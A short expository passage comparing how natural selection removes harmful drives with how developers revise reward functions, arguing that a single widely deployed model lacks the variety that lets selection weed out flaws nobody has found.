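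Natural selection also removed harmful drives over many generations, while developers may revise a reward function several times in a single year. Each revision is faster and better informed than a mutation, but developers can fix only the faults they find. Selection could remove a harmful preference without anyone understanding it, as long as some animals lacked the preference and survived. A company that gives one model to millions of people has less of this variety, because every copy has the same flaw.
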